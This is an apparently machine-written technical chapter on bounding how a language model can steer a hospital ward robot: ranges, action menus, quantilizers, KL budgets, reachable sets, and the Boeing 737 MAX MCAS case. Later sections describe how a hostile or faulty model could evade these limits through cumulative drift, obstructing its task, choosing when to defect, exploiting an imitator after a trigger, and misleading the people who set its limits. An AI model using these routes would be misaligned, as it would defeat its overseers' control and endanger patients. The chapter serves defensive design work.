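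A change that makes the robot more cautious can still be too abrupt. At the speeds used earlier, the ward robot needs 1.91 metres of clearance, and an extra metre from the model raises this to 2.91. If somebody is 2.5 metres away when the change takes effect, the robot has to brake at once, which is safe under the collision proof but could spill the soup. Phasing in the extra metre over two seconds would be gentler, but the patient would not have the full margin until the two seconds were over. The original 1.91 metres should apply throughout that time.

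## Deciding how much influence to allow

The ward robot's collision proof holds at a top speed of 0.2 m/s and at 1 m/s, so it doesn't help engineers decide which of those speeds the language model should be free to choose. That depends on harms the proof leaves out, such as late deliveries. For each such harm, engineers can set the limit in four steps:

1. Name the harm as something they can calculate, such as minutes of delay.
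2. Decide how much of it is tolerable.
3. Compute the worst permitted behaviour, which is the most harmful sequence of choices that the limit allows.
4. Shrink the limit until that behaviour is tolerable.

Suppose the hospital will accept three minutes for a 60-metre trip. At 0.2 m/s the trip takes five minutes, so the engineers raise the lowest permitted top speed to 0.4 m/s, which cuts the trip to 150 seconds. But the model can also request an extra metre of clearance. Without it, the robot can pass patients sitting a metre from its path at 0.4 m/s, because the clearance formula requires only 0.77 metres at that speed. With the extra metre, the robot needs 1.21 metres even to start moving, so in the worst case it waits there forever. The engineers therefore allow the extra metre for at most 30 seconds per trip. The worst trip then takes 180 seconds, plus a little more if the model splits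 the 30 seconds into many short stops.

Checking the two settings separately would have missed the endless wait, so the third step has to consider everything the model may do, in every possible order.

### Certifying a range of settings

Some ranges follow from an existing proof. The ward robot's proof covers any speed, so engineers can try different speeds in the clearance formula. If the robot's laser scanner detects people reliably up to 3 metres away, a top speed of 1.4 m/s is acceptable because it needs 2.87 metres of clearance. A top speed of 1.5 m/s needs 3.14 metres, which is beyond the scanner's reliable range. The model may therefore choose any top speed up to 1.4 m/s without a new proof. AlphaAdj's cap also defines a range, but that range changes with distance and speed.

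No such formula gives the average speed of a predictive controller with a particular set of weights, so engineers have to test. Gassol Puigjaner, Prajapat and colleagues (2025), in *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC*, describe COAT-MPC, which starts from weights known to perform acceptably and expands the permitted set cautiously. After each test it updates a statistical lower bound $l$ on performance. It also assumes that performance changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between settings. New weights $\theta$ are acceptable if, for some weights $\theta'$ already in the set,

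$$l(\theta') - L\,d(\theta,\theta') \ge \tau$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two settings and $\tau$ is the lowest tolerable performance.

On the ward, $\tau$ could be an average speed of 0.5 m/s on a test route. If a gentleness weight of 2 gives at least 0.8 m/s, and each unit of weight changes the speed by at most 0.1 m/s, weights up to 5 are acceptable. If a test at a weight of 5 then gives at least 0.65 m/s, weights up to 6.5 are acceptable.

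To save tests, COAT-MPC identifies the most promising weights that might meet the performance threshold, then tests the nearest permitted weights whose performance is still uncertain. Gassol Puigjaner and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all the weights it tests meet the threshold. On a 1:28-scale racing car, it violated the threshold less often than the methods it was compared with.

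The proof holds only if the starting weights are acceptable and the value of $L$ is correct. It concerns performance, such as lap time, so the controller's hard constraints are still needed to prevent collisions. Each test uses one fixed set of weights, so it doesn't cover changing the weights during a lap.

A fixed range also has to account for the worst conditions the machine might meet. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove safety in advance but leave the machine's unknown properties as bounded symbols. As measurements tighten the bounds, the controller gains more freedom.

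One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point. A commanded acceleration of $u$ produces an actual acceleration of $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. If $B$ is the hardest braking command, the train can rely on a braking rate of

$$\underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi}$$

where $\underline{\theta}$ is the lower bound on $\theta$ and $\bar{\varphi}$ the upper bound on $\varphi$. At 20 m/s, with $B = 1$ m/s² and bounds of 0.5 and 0.1, the guaranteed rate is 0.4 m/s² and the train must allow 500 metres to stop. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, it needs only 235 metres.

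Tightening a bound must only make the invariant more permissive. Otherwise, a new measurement could turn a state that the controller had treated as safe into an unsafe one. Each rule for updating a bound needs its own proof, and the overall guarantee is probabilistic because the measurements are noisy.

If a property varies from place to place, the bound has to loosen as the machine moves away from where it measured that property. Feng, Zhu and colleagues do this for tracks whose slope changes gradually. The ward's floor can go from dry to wet in a single step, so braking well in one spot is weak evidence that the machine will brake well in the next. The measurements should also come from sensors that the language model can't influence.

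### Limiting the loss that accumulates

A range limits each choice separately, but many small losses can add up to a large one. A set-valued policy, or menu of permitted actions, can limit the total loss.

Engineers start with a base policy they trust. Let $V(s)$ be its expected total reward from state $s$, with a reward $t$ steps in the future multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. The loss from taking action $a$ once and then returning to the base policy is

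$$\ell(s,a) = V(s) - \big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the next state. The menu contains only actions with a loss of at most $\varepsilon$.

Let $\rho$ be the largest total loss that any sequence of permitted choices can cause, from any state. The first choice costs at most $\varepsilon$. The remaining choices cost at most $\rho$, discounted by one step. Therefore

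$$\rho \le \varepsilon + \gamma\rho, \quad \text{so} \quad \rho \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With a loss of 0.01 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total can reach 1.0, a hundred times the loss from one step. To keep the total within 0.1, the menu can allow a loss of at most 0.001 per step.

The discount factor can hide serious harm. The ward robot makes ten decisions a second, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, an event a minute away counts for only 0.24% of its full value. If the robot is a minute from room 12 and every tenth of a second adds a penalty of 0.1 before discounting, the total discounted penalty is 9.976 if it arrives on time and 10 if it never arrives, so losing the whole delivery adds only 0.024. For a task with a definite end, engineers should instead cap the total undiscounted delay for the whole trip, as a risk budget caps the chance of an accident.

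The bound $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ is also often too high because it assumes that every step loses the maximum. When engineers know the plant model, they can compute the value $W$ of the worst permitted behaviour exactly by solving

$$W(s) = \min_{a \in \text{menu}(s)} \big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[W(s')]\big)$$

This is the usual calculation for finding the best policy, with the worst permitted action in place of the best one.

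Deciding how much influence to allow becomes much harder when the plant model is uncertain. In *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, Song and Marrero (2026) build menus of actions that keep total loss within a limit under every plausible model, measured against the best policy for that model. They prove that even checking a menu with one action per state is NP-hard when rewards and probabilities can vary independently, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case. If some actions matter more than others, finding the most valuable menu within the loss limit is NP-hard even with a single known model.

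Checking only the extreme values, or corners, of the uncertain range can miss the largest loss. In one example with three states, the largest loss at the corners was about 1.43, but a point inside the range gave 1.63. With a loss limit of 1.5, the corner check would have passed even though the loss could exceed the limit.

Song and Marrero therefore compute upper bounds on the loss. They start with a menu that meets the limit and add one action at a time, keeping each action only if the new bound is still within the limit. This method may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one. In 30 small test cases, one version of it found the largest possible menu 26 times and no menu the other four times.

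Song and Marrero's main application is treating high blood pressure. Each year for ten years, a doctor and patient choose from a menu of drug combinations. The loss limit was 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, so the limit is about eleven healthy days. Song and Marrero chose it because earlier research found that a difference of 0.03 on a standard health scale is clinically important. They treated the limit as that difference lasting one year.

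Of the 32.0 million modelled adults with more than one suitable treatment, 93.6% could have a menu that offered a real choice and met the limit. These figures come from 4,590 survey participants, weighted to represent the US population groups in the study. The plausible models shifted each patient's whole forecast of blood pressure and cholesterol up or down within a wide band, keeping each measure on the same side of its forecast in all future years. Of the menus built from the forecast alone, 99.8% broke the limit under at least one of these shifts. The median worst loss the researchers found for menus built this way was 0.30 QALYs, ten times the limit.

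Clinicians and patients choose from these menus, but the bound would also apply to a language model that picked from them. It already assumes the most harmful permitted choices, so it holds regardless of who chooses or why, and Song and Marrero show that choosing at random or according to past events can't make the result worse. For patients with a real choice, the worst choices reduced the expected outcome by an average of 0.0067 QALYs, or about two and a half days, if the central forecast was right. But these are averages over possible outcomes, and an individual patient can still fare much worse.

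The chooser must also have no information about what will happen beyond what the plant model's state contains. Suppose a drug harms one patient in a hundred, and the plant model includes this risk only as an average. A language model with access to allergy records could choose the drug only for the patients it would harm. The average loss could then exceed the limit even though every choice came from the menu. A clinician can use the same records to choose better than the plant model predicts, which is one reason to offer a menu.

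### Limiting departures from a trusted policy

Engineers can't always name the harm in advance, but if they have a policy that rarely causes serious harm of any kind, they can limit how much more likely the language model makes each of that policy's actions.

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* does this by choosing at random from the best-scoring part of the trusted policy's actions. If $D(a)$ is the probability that the trusted policy takes action $a$, a quantilizer that draws from the top fraction $q$ takes it with probability

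$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

The trusted policy might be the mix of routes that experienced porters take. If they block the resuscitation room on one trip in 10,000, a quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of their routes blocks it on at most one trip in 1,000. The same tenfold limit applies to every other harm, including those nobody has thought of. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor showed that a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted policy, and one with $q = 0.01$ at most 100 times.

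The language model can supply the ranking, but trusted software has to make the random draw. The software could also draw ten routes from the porters' mix and let the model pick one. The model can only pick a route that was drawn, so no route becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the mix.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains that the guarantee requires a limit on how much the score can undervalue an action. Without one, a few wonderful routes could offset some terrible ones in the porters' average, and the quantilizer might pick only the terrible ones.

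Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In all three, the quantilizers beat agents trained to maximise the score. But compared with imitating the demonstrations, they did substantially better in only one task and somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task in which the guarantee applied.

The bound also weakens quickly over repeated choices. Suppose an accident requires six choices in a row, each of which the porters make 10% of the time, so that they cause it once in a million trips. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% at every choice could make all six choices, and therefore the accident, certain. To keep the total factor at 10 over 1,000 decisions, the software could make each action only about 0.23% more likely than before. Quantilizing over complete plans is usually better because the factor then applies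 only once.

### What a KL budget allows

Developers often use a different measure when they train language models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives the standard definition of the *KL divergence* between a new policy $P$ and a base policy $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of the new policy from the base policy is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes its own behaviour than the base policy does, measured in nats. In training, developers typically subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to discourage the model from moving far from the base policy.

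A budget of a few nats sounds strict but permits a lot. Take an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy, and a new policy that behaves exactly like the base policy on the runs where the event happens. Each of those runs becomes a million times as likely, so the divergence is

$$\ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.8 \text{ nats}$$

A budget of about 13.8 nats therefore lets the model make the event certain. Smaller budgets also leave a lot of room because the divergence is an average. A policy can make the event vastly more likely on some runs and pay for it by changing almost nothing on the others. Limiting the largest ratio, as a quantilizer does, prevents this:

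| Budget | Highest chance of the event with a KL limit | Highest chance if the limit applies to the largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.00011% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 5 nats | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 2.2% |
| 13.8 nats | 100% | 100% |

*Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing the risk that a language model reproduces copyrighted text, can use either limit. It divides a budget for the whole text among the tokens and enforces that budget as the model writes. The paper recommends the KL limit for copyright because it describes the worst-case limit as too restrictive. Engineers worried about a single catastrophic action would need the worst-case limit.

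The budget must cover the whole task, because a limit of 0.07 nats per token allows up to 14 nats over a 200-token plan. A penalty during training isn't an influence limit, because nothing enforces it once the model is running.

### When the trusted policy is only an imitation

A base language model predicts what people would write, and its predictions can be wrong, so it is not equivalent to a trusted person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this difference undermines KL limits for advanced agents.

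Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, but the imitator can't rule it out and so gives it a tiny probability. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does something they never do. Training makes the imitator assign high probability to what people do, but doesn't ensure that it excludes everything they wouldn't do.

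Cohen and colleagues then show how an agent could exploit this. An ideal imitator gives weight to every hypothesis that fits its data, and more weight to simple ones. One hypothesis is that the porters will always drive as they have so far. Another is that they will do so until the first fire alarm and then maximise the robot's delivery score regardless of the consequences. If the records contain no fire alarm, both hypotheses fit equally well.

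The second hypothesis takes longer to describe. If it needs 20 more bits, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the probability of the first, which is still above zero. An agent can wait for an alarm and then follow the second hypothesis. Its total divergence from the imitator is then about 13.9 nats, however long it continues, because after the switch the imitator also predicts the new behaviour.

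More data helps little. Records of fire alarms would rule out this hypothesis, but there will always be some simple event that has never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows extremely slowly as records accumulate, so the safe KL budget can also grow only extremely slowly.

An experiment with the language model Mixtral tested part of the argument. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The conversation was 256 tokens long, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats relative to the base model. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. Silence from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the agent used much of its budget early on to establish mutual silence, and maintaining that silence used almost none of the rest.

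With 10 nats, the agent also answered with silence, but less consistently. This budget is enough to make a one-in-22,000 event certain, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who kept answering with silence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common, despite the lower average divergence per token. GPT-3.5 judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons.

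This experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily steer an imitator into simple, undesirable behaviour. The full argument also depends on the most rewarding strategies usually being simple, which the experiment doesn't test. The theory assumes an ideal imitator that nobody can build, and Cohen and colleagues say the systems they tested were too weak to show the complete failure.

Their proposed solution is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. If one of those hypotheses gives zero probability to the porters taking an action, so does the imitator, and no finite KL budget allows the agent to take it. When the hypotheses disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. With high probability, a KL limit relative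 to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the trusted people themselves. But nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model.

Other researchers have tried to make the reward conservative instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to give low scores when its estimates are uncertain. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained with the pessimistic model did better without it. This suggests that a KL penalty may be unnecessary when the reward is hard to exploit, but the experiments don't guarantee any limit on what the policy can do in a new situation.

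Engineers can avoid this problem in the ward robot by writing the trusted policy themselves instead of using a learned imitator, whose uncertainty the model could exploit. If the policy is a route planner that chooses at random among ten checked routes, its probabilities are known, and any unchecked route has a probability of exactly zero.

### What each limit costs in usefulness

A certified range excludes every setting that engineers can't prove or test, including some that would have been fine. The ward robot could probably drive safely at 1.5 m/s in most corridors, but it isn't allowed to do so anywhere if its scanner can confirm only 3 metres. Adaptive bounds allow some of the excluded settings once enough evidence has arrived.

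Menus shrink as uncertainty grows. In a sensitivity test on 244 patients, Song and Marrero found menus with a real choice for every patient when the forecasts were exact or the uncertainty band was half its original width. At least 234 patients had such menus with the original band, and at least 155 did with a band twice as wide. When every reward and probability could vary independently, their method produced no acceptable menu for any randomly generated problem with eight or more states. Menus therefore work best when a few shared factors explain most of the uncertainty.

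Staying close to a trusted policy limits how much the model can improve on it. A quantilizer that draws from the porters' top 10% of routes won't reliably take the best one and will never find a route they don't use. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could also hold back a system more capable than people. Their pessimistic imitator needs somebody available to help, although it should request help less often over time.

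Strong KL penalties have a similar drawback in training. *ARMOR* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with a penalty for moving away from its best version so far. In the experiments, stability traded off against improvement, and a very strong penalty discouraged all changes, including useful ones.

For the ward robot, engineers can name most of the harms they want to limit, so a range of speeds and a cap on total delay are easier to justify than a KL budget. But if the model can't set the top speed below 0.4 m/s, the nurse can no longer use it to slow the robot to 0.2 m/s for a patient who has just come out of surgery. The hospital could let the nurse accept a five-minute delivery for that trip, provided that the nurse gives the permission and the model doesn't infer it from the message.

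## Harmful steering within the limits

The ward robot's language model could misread its camera images, follow instructions someone has slipped into its input, or have learned a harmful goal in training. The limits and the worst behaviour they permit are the same in all three cases.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose the robot waits between trips in a marked bay. The model may shift the waiting place by up to 0.1 metres at a time, for example to let a bed past. Before each shift, software moves the waiting place 5% of the way back towards the bay. If $x(k)$ is the distance from the bay after $k$ shifts and $u$ is the model's next shift, then

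$$x(k+1) = 0.95\,x(k) + u, \qquad |u| \le 0.1$$

If the model always shifts in the same direction, the waiting place moves quickly at first and then slows down. At 2 metres from the bay, the software would take back 5% of 2 metres, which is exactly the 0.1 metres that the model can add. The waiting place therefore never gets farther away than

$$\frac{0.1}{1 - 0.95} = 2.0 \text{ metres}$$

The bound on the total loss from a menu of actions came from the same kind of sum.

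Without the correction, the factor is 1.0 instead of 0.95, so earlier shifts don't shrink. After 1,000 shifts the robot could be waiting 100 metres away, even though every shift stayed within the same limit.

| Shifts | With the 5% correction, always the same way | No correction, always the same way | No correction, random directions (typical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 m | 1 m | 0.3 m |
| 50 | 1.85 m | 5 m | 0.7 m |
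| 100 | 1.99 m | 10 m | 1.0 m |
| 1,000 | 2.00 m | 100 m | 3.2 m |

The last column shows why ordinary testing can be misleading. Scattered mistakes mostly cancel out, so a test with a benign model might find a drift of 3 metres where 100 is possible. The shifts would not cancel if the model were deliberately harmful, or if a persistent fault, such as a crooked camera, made every bed look too close on the same side.

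The remedy is a cumulative budget. The software measures the waiting place's distance from the bay, not from its last position, and rejects any shift that would take it more than 1 metre away. But the robot then can't make room for a bed that needs 1.2 metres. A budget for the total distance moved would be stricter, and better suited to limiting wear than drift, since ten shifts back and forth would use up a metre even if the robot ended where it began.

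### Computing everything the model could reach

The general method is a reachability check that covers every permitted sequence of choices instead of a single plan. For the waiting place, each reachable set follows from the one before:

$$R_{k+1} = \{0.95\,x + u : x \in R_k,\; |u| \le 0.1\}$$

The robot starts in the bay, so $R_0$ contains only zero. After one shift the set covers 0.1 metres on either side of the bay, after two shifts 0.195 metres, and eventually almost 2 metres. If the doorway of the resuscitation room is 1.5 metres from the bay, the design fails. A 10% correction lowers the limit to 1 metre, which puts the doorway out of reach, but it also undoes useful shifts sooner.

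A reachable set can reveal a danger that testing only a constant push would miss. Suppose the robot's steering overcorrects, so that if it is 1 metre to the left of its line, it is 0.95 metres to the right at the next step. If the model always pushes left by 0.1 metres, the robot never strays more than 0.1 metres from its line. If the model alternates between left and right pushes of the same size, each push adds to the swing and the offset approaches 2 metres.

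Much of the work on this method concerns attackers who falsify sensor readings but keep each falsification too small to set off an alarm. The alarm threshold restricts the attacker much as an influence limit restricts a language model. With several state variables, the exact set of states the attacker could reach can have a complicated shape, so *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2018) encloses it in an ellipsoid.

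The paper proposes measuring security by the volume of the reachable set. Volume is useful for comparing designs, but a set with a small volume can still extend dangerously far in one direction. An ellipse 20 metres long and 0.1 metres wide has half the area of a circle 2 metres across, yet it extends ten times as far from its centre. Engineers should therefore also check whether the set includes places or conditions they want to avoid.

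*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) describes a trade-off between two ways of computing the bounds. One gives looser bounds but lets engineers adjust the controller in the same calculation to make the set smaller. The other uses geometry and gives very tight bounds.

*Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023) notes that the set stays bounded in the long run if the inputs are bounded and the system is stable. For the waiting place, stability means a factor between -1 and 1. The model must also be unable to change the factor, because switching between stable settings can make a system unstable.

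If random noise has no maximum size, the system could in principle reach any state. *Co-design for Security and Performance* (2019) cuts the noise off at a chosen probability to keep the set of reachable states bounded, so states outside the set are very unlikely but still possible.

### When the trusted controller is itself learned

Engineers may have no convenient equations for computing the reachable set of a controller that learned by trial and error, but they can instead train it to cope with interference. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler et al., 2019) treats this as a game between a policy trained to maximize reward and an adversary, with limited control, trained to reduce it.

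In one version, the adversary sometimes takes over completely and performs the worst possible action. In the other, it always supplies a share $\alpha$ of the action:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{adversary}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the adversary has no effect. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a top speed of 1 m/s, a policy that commands motion away from a bed at 0.5 m/s still produces 0.35 m/s in that direction in the worst case. The best policy against takeovers can be a fixed rule with one action per state, while the best policy against a constant share may have to choose actions at random.

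If a language model holds the adversary's share, training against the worst use of that share prepares the controller for a bad model. This training does not prove that the controller has found the best defence. A controller trained against interference may also perform worse when there is none.

*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) continues with the takeover version and judges a policy by its lowest expected total reward when the adversary takes over with probability at most $\rho$ at each step. If the ward robot passes 20 junctions, a wrong turn adds a minute, and $\rho$ is 5%, the expected delay is at most one minute.

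This holds only if trusted software decides at random when the model gets control. A language model that chooses when to take control could turn correctly at 95% of junctions and take the wrong turn whenever a delivery is urgent. Its overall error rate would look acceptable, but the urgent deliveries would all be late.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). On both flights, conventional flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. MCAS contained no language model, but it is relevant here because it had a limit on each activation and no effective limit on the total.

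The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted farther forward. They tend to push the nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is already high. MCAS countered this by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Each command moved the stabilizer a fixed amount from its current position, according to the US regulator's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2022).

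In the original design, one MCAS activation could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, out of a physical maximum of 4.2 degrees nose-down. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because flight tests showed that MCAS needed more movement at low speeds. These figures come from the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency. The higher limit reduced the number of uncorrected activations needed to reach the maximum from seven to two.

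The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On the Indonesian flight, Lion Air 610, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right. On the Ethiopian flight the difference was about 59 degrees. Both false readings were high enough to activate MCAS.

The pilots could raise the nose again with switches on the control wheel, but this also reset MCAS. If the reading was still high, MCAS issued a new command five seconds after they released the switches. The new command started from the stabilizer's current position, so any movement the pilots had not undone carried over. Suppose each activation adds 2.5 degrees and the pilots undo 2 degrees each time. The stabilizer then reaches its maximum on the fifth activation, even though the pilots responded to each earlier one.

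Lion Air 610 had more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in about its last six minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. The captain kept the aircraft under control by correcting them. He then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The force on the control column reached 103 pounds, well above the 75 pounds the regulations allow for short periods, and the aircraft still descended. In Ethiopia, four activations preceded the crash.

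Boeing's engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed that pilots would undo each movement. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's majority staff prepared, quotes a 2016 email in which an engineer wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". The engineer did not otherwise consider it a safety problem.

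Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to an unintended movement within about four seconds was weak. In a simulator, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds, with a result that the pilot called catastrophic. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests also left out the other alarms that the same faulty sensor would set off.

The crashes had other causes besides the missing limit on the total. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault, switched off the electric stabilizer control after 12 activations and landed safely. KNKT also found failings in maintenance, training and teamwork. The NTSB (2023) objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to human performance. But if a per-step limit is safe only when people fully correct every step, engineers have to include those people's likely mistakes in the worst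 case.

Boeing's revised software has several limits that the original lacked:

- MCAS activates once at most each time the angle of attack becomes high. Interruptions by the pilots no longer earn it a fresh allowance.
- The software compares the stabilizer's position with its position when MCAS first activated. If the difference gets too large for the pilots to control the aircraft with the column alone, MCAS shuts down for the rest of the flight.
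- MCAS also shuts down for the rest of the flight if the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time.

A shutdown also disables Speed Trim, a related function that helps keep the aircraft's speed stable, so one bent sensor can now remove both functions. Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft's behaviour near a stall with and without them and found that it met the rules either way.

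The second limit's reference position resets after a minute on autopilot or five minutes of manual flight at a normal angle of attack. How well a cumulative budget limits drift depends on its reset rule. If the ward robot's 1-metre budget restarted after each trip from wherever the robot was waiting, the waiting place could again drift the length of the ward.

### Harms that the specification leaves out

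A budget limits the total of some quantity, and for many harms nobody has chosen a quantity to measure. Suppose the robot delivers 20 meals, one every three minutes, so the first patient eats after three minutes and the last after an hour. Every delivery sequence is equally safe and takes equally long, so the model could put the same patient last at every mealtime.

Energy use and wear can go unnoticed in the same way. If the battery lasts for 9 kilometres, the robot can make 150 trips on a 60-metre route but only 50 on a 180-metre route. The longer route takes three minutes at 1 m/s, so it still meets the hospital's limit on delay. If the model may change the top speed every two seconds, it can do so 14,400 times in an eight-hour shift and wear out the brakes and motors early.

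Privacy is harder to put into numbers. The robot is allowed to wait anywhere safe, including a spot where its camera can see into a bathroom. It can also reveal private information by following a reasonable request. If it always slows down outside the rooms of patients who have had surgery, visitors can tell which patients have had surgery.

The choice between safe destinations can matter more than the route. A harbour vessel with an injured passenger might be able to dock safely at three berths, only one of which has an ambulance nearby. A proof that the vessel reaches a safe berth holds whichever of the three it uses.

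Engineers can add rules against each of these harms, but every rule takes something away:

| Harm | Added rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The same patient always comes last | Rotate the order; only staff can make exceptions | Staff must enter every urgent case |
| Wear | Allow at most 100 increases in speed per shift | Once they run out, the robot stays slow |
| Wasted energy | Limit each delivery to 100 metres | The robot can't go the long way round when the short way is blocked |
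| Loss of privacy | Close the camera's shutter in marked areas | The model can't see hazards there |
| A poor choice of berth | Require medical help nearby when the crew reports an injury | The list of berths must be up to date |

Added rules can also conflict. If the rotation requires the robot to serve room 4 next, and the only open route there is 120 metres long, the distance rule leaves no permitted delivery. Someone has to decide in advance which rule takes priority. Each new yes-or-no fact that a rule depends on can double the number of states a shield has to cover, so ten such facts can multiply that number by 1,024.

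No list of rules will cover every harm. Keeping the model close to a trusted policy gives some protection against harms that nobody has listed, but a KL budget can still permit a terrible choice on rare occasions.

### Preventing the robot from doing its job

A model can also cause harm by obstructing the task, since a robot that stops moving still satisfies its collision proof. In *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), manipulated images made models that control robots ignore later instructions, with an average attack success rate of 76.2%.

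With a deadline, a monitor can detect the failure only once the tray is late. A *progress requirement* lets it detect the failure sooner. For example, the remaining distance to room 12 might have to fall by at least 10 metres every 30 seconds, so that a 60-metre trip takes at most three minutes. If the robot falls behind, the software discards the model's settings and finishes the trip on a checked route. Liveness proofs rely on steadily decreasing quantities like this remaining distance.

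Detours need their own limit. Otherwise the model could keep switching corridors whenever the robot had nearly arrived. If the model may change the route twice per trip, and each change may add at most 40 metres, the robot travels at most 140 metres. With the same progress requirement, that takes at most seven minutes. But if a third corridor turns out to be blocked, the robot has to wait for a person to help.

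The robot can't be guaranteed to make progress when people block the corridor. It must wait for a patient standing in its way, however late the tray is, so the progress timer has to pause when the robot's own sensors detect that the way is blocked. But a model could then keep the timer paused all morning by choosing the most crowded corridor. Engineers can limit the total pause to, say, five minutes per trip, after which the robot calls a nurse to collect the tray. This limits how long the failure stays hidden, but the nurse has to do the robot's work.

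The model can also force the system into its fallback by sending invalid requests or none at all, so the calculation of the worst permitted behaviour has to include the fallback. For example, the harbour vessel holds its position when it receives an invalid request, which means a model could keep it in the wrong place just by sending invalid requests.

A fallback that completes the task without the model removes most of this power. For the ward robot, it could be a fixed route at a fixed speed. The engineers then have to build and check a second way of doing the job, and patients who need a gentler ride don't get one while the fallback is in control.

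### Influencing the people who set the limits

A model that cannot exceed a limit might still influence the people who can change it. The nurse can permit a five-minute delivery, and the hospital's engineers can raise the robot's top speed.

The model's explanations can sound sensible even when it has misunderstood the scene, which can mislead engineers. The record of its behaviour can mislead them too. If the model chose crowded corridors all week, the log would show many late deliveries, and the engineers might conclude that the robot needs a higher top speed. The model would not have to intend this, since a harmless preference for certain corridors would produce the same log.

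Limits can also widen in small steps. Four increases of 10% take the top speed from 1 m/s to 1.46 m/s, which is more than the 1.4 m/s the robot's scanner can support. Each increase looks small compared with the current limit. As with the waiting place, reviewers should measure the change from the original value.

The history of MCAS shows how a limit can widen without a full review, although no AI was involved. Boeing had a technical reason to raise the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but it did not update all the safety documents. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the FAA group that oversaw pilot training did not learn of it until after the first crash, according to the House committee's report. While Boeing was redesigning MCAS, that group had agreed to let the company remove it from the pilots' manual.

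Separate approval reduces these risks. The person who approves a wider limit should rely on a new calculation of the worst permitted behaviour and on test trips that the model did not plan, not on the model's arguments. Everyone whose safety analysis used the old limit should have to confirm that the analysis still holds. For a temporary change on the ward, the software should write the nurse's prompt itself and state the new speed and the extra two and a half minutes of travel. The permission should expire at the end of the trip.

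Such approval is slow, so a useful change might wait for weeks. It can also exclude good evidence, because the model may be the only part of the system that detected why the deliveries were late. A nurse who gets 20 approval prompts in a shift may stop reading them. The software should therefore limit their number, though the limit will sometimes block a request that the nurse would have wanted to grant.

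### How much do tight limits leave to worry about?

There is a good argument that very tight limits make most of these dangers minor. If the model can choose only among a few speeds, rooms and routes, engineers can calculate the longest delay, the greatest drift and the most energy it could waste. These maximums also hold for any successor model, however clever or hostile. If a maximum is too high, the engineers can tighten the limit that allows it. Nearby staff can also push a badly placed robot out of the way.

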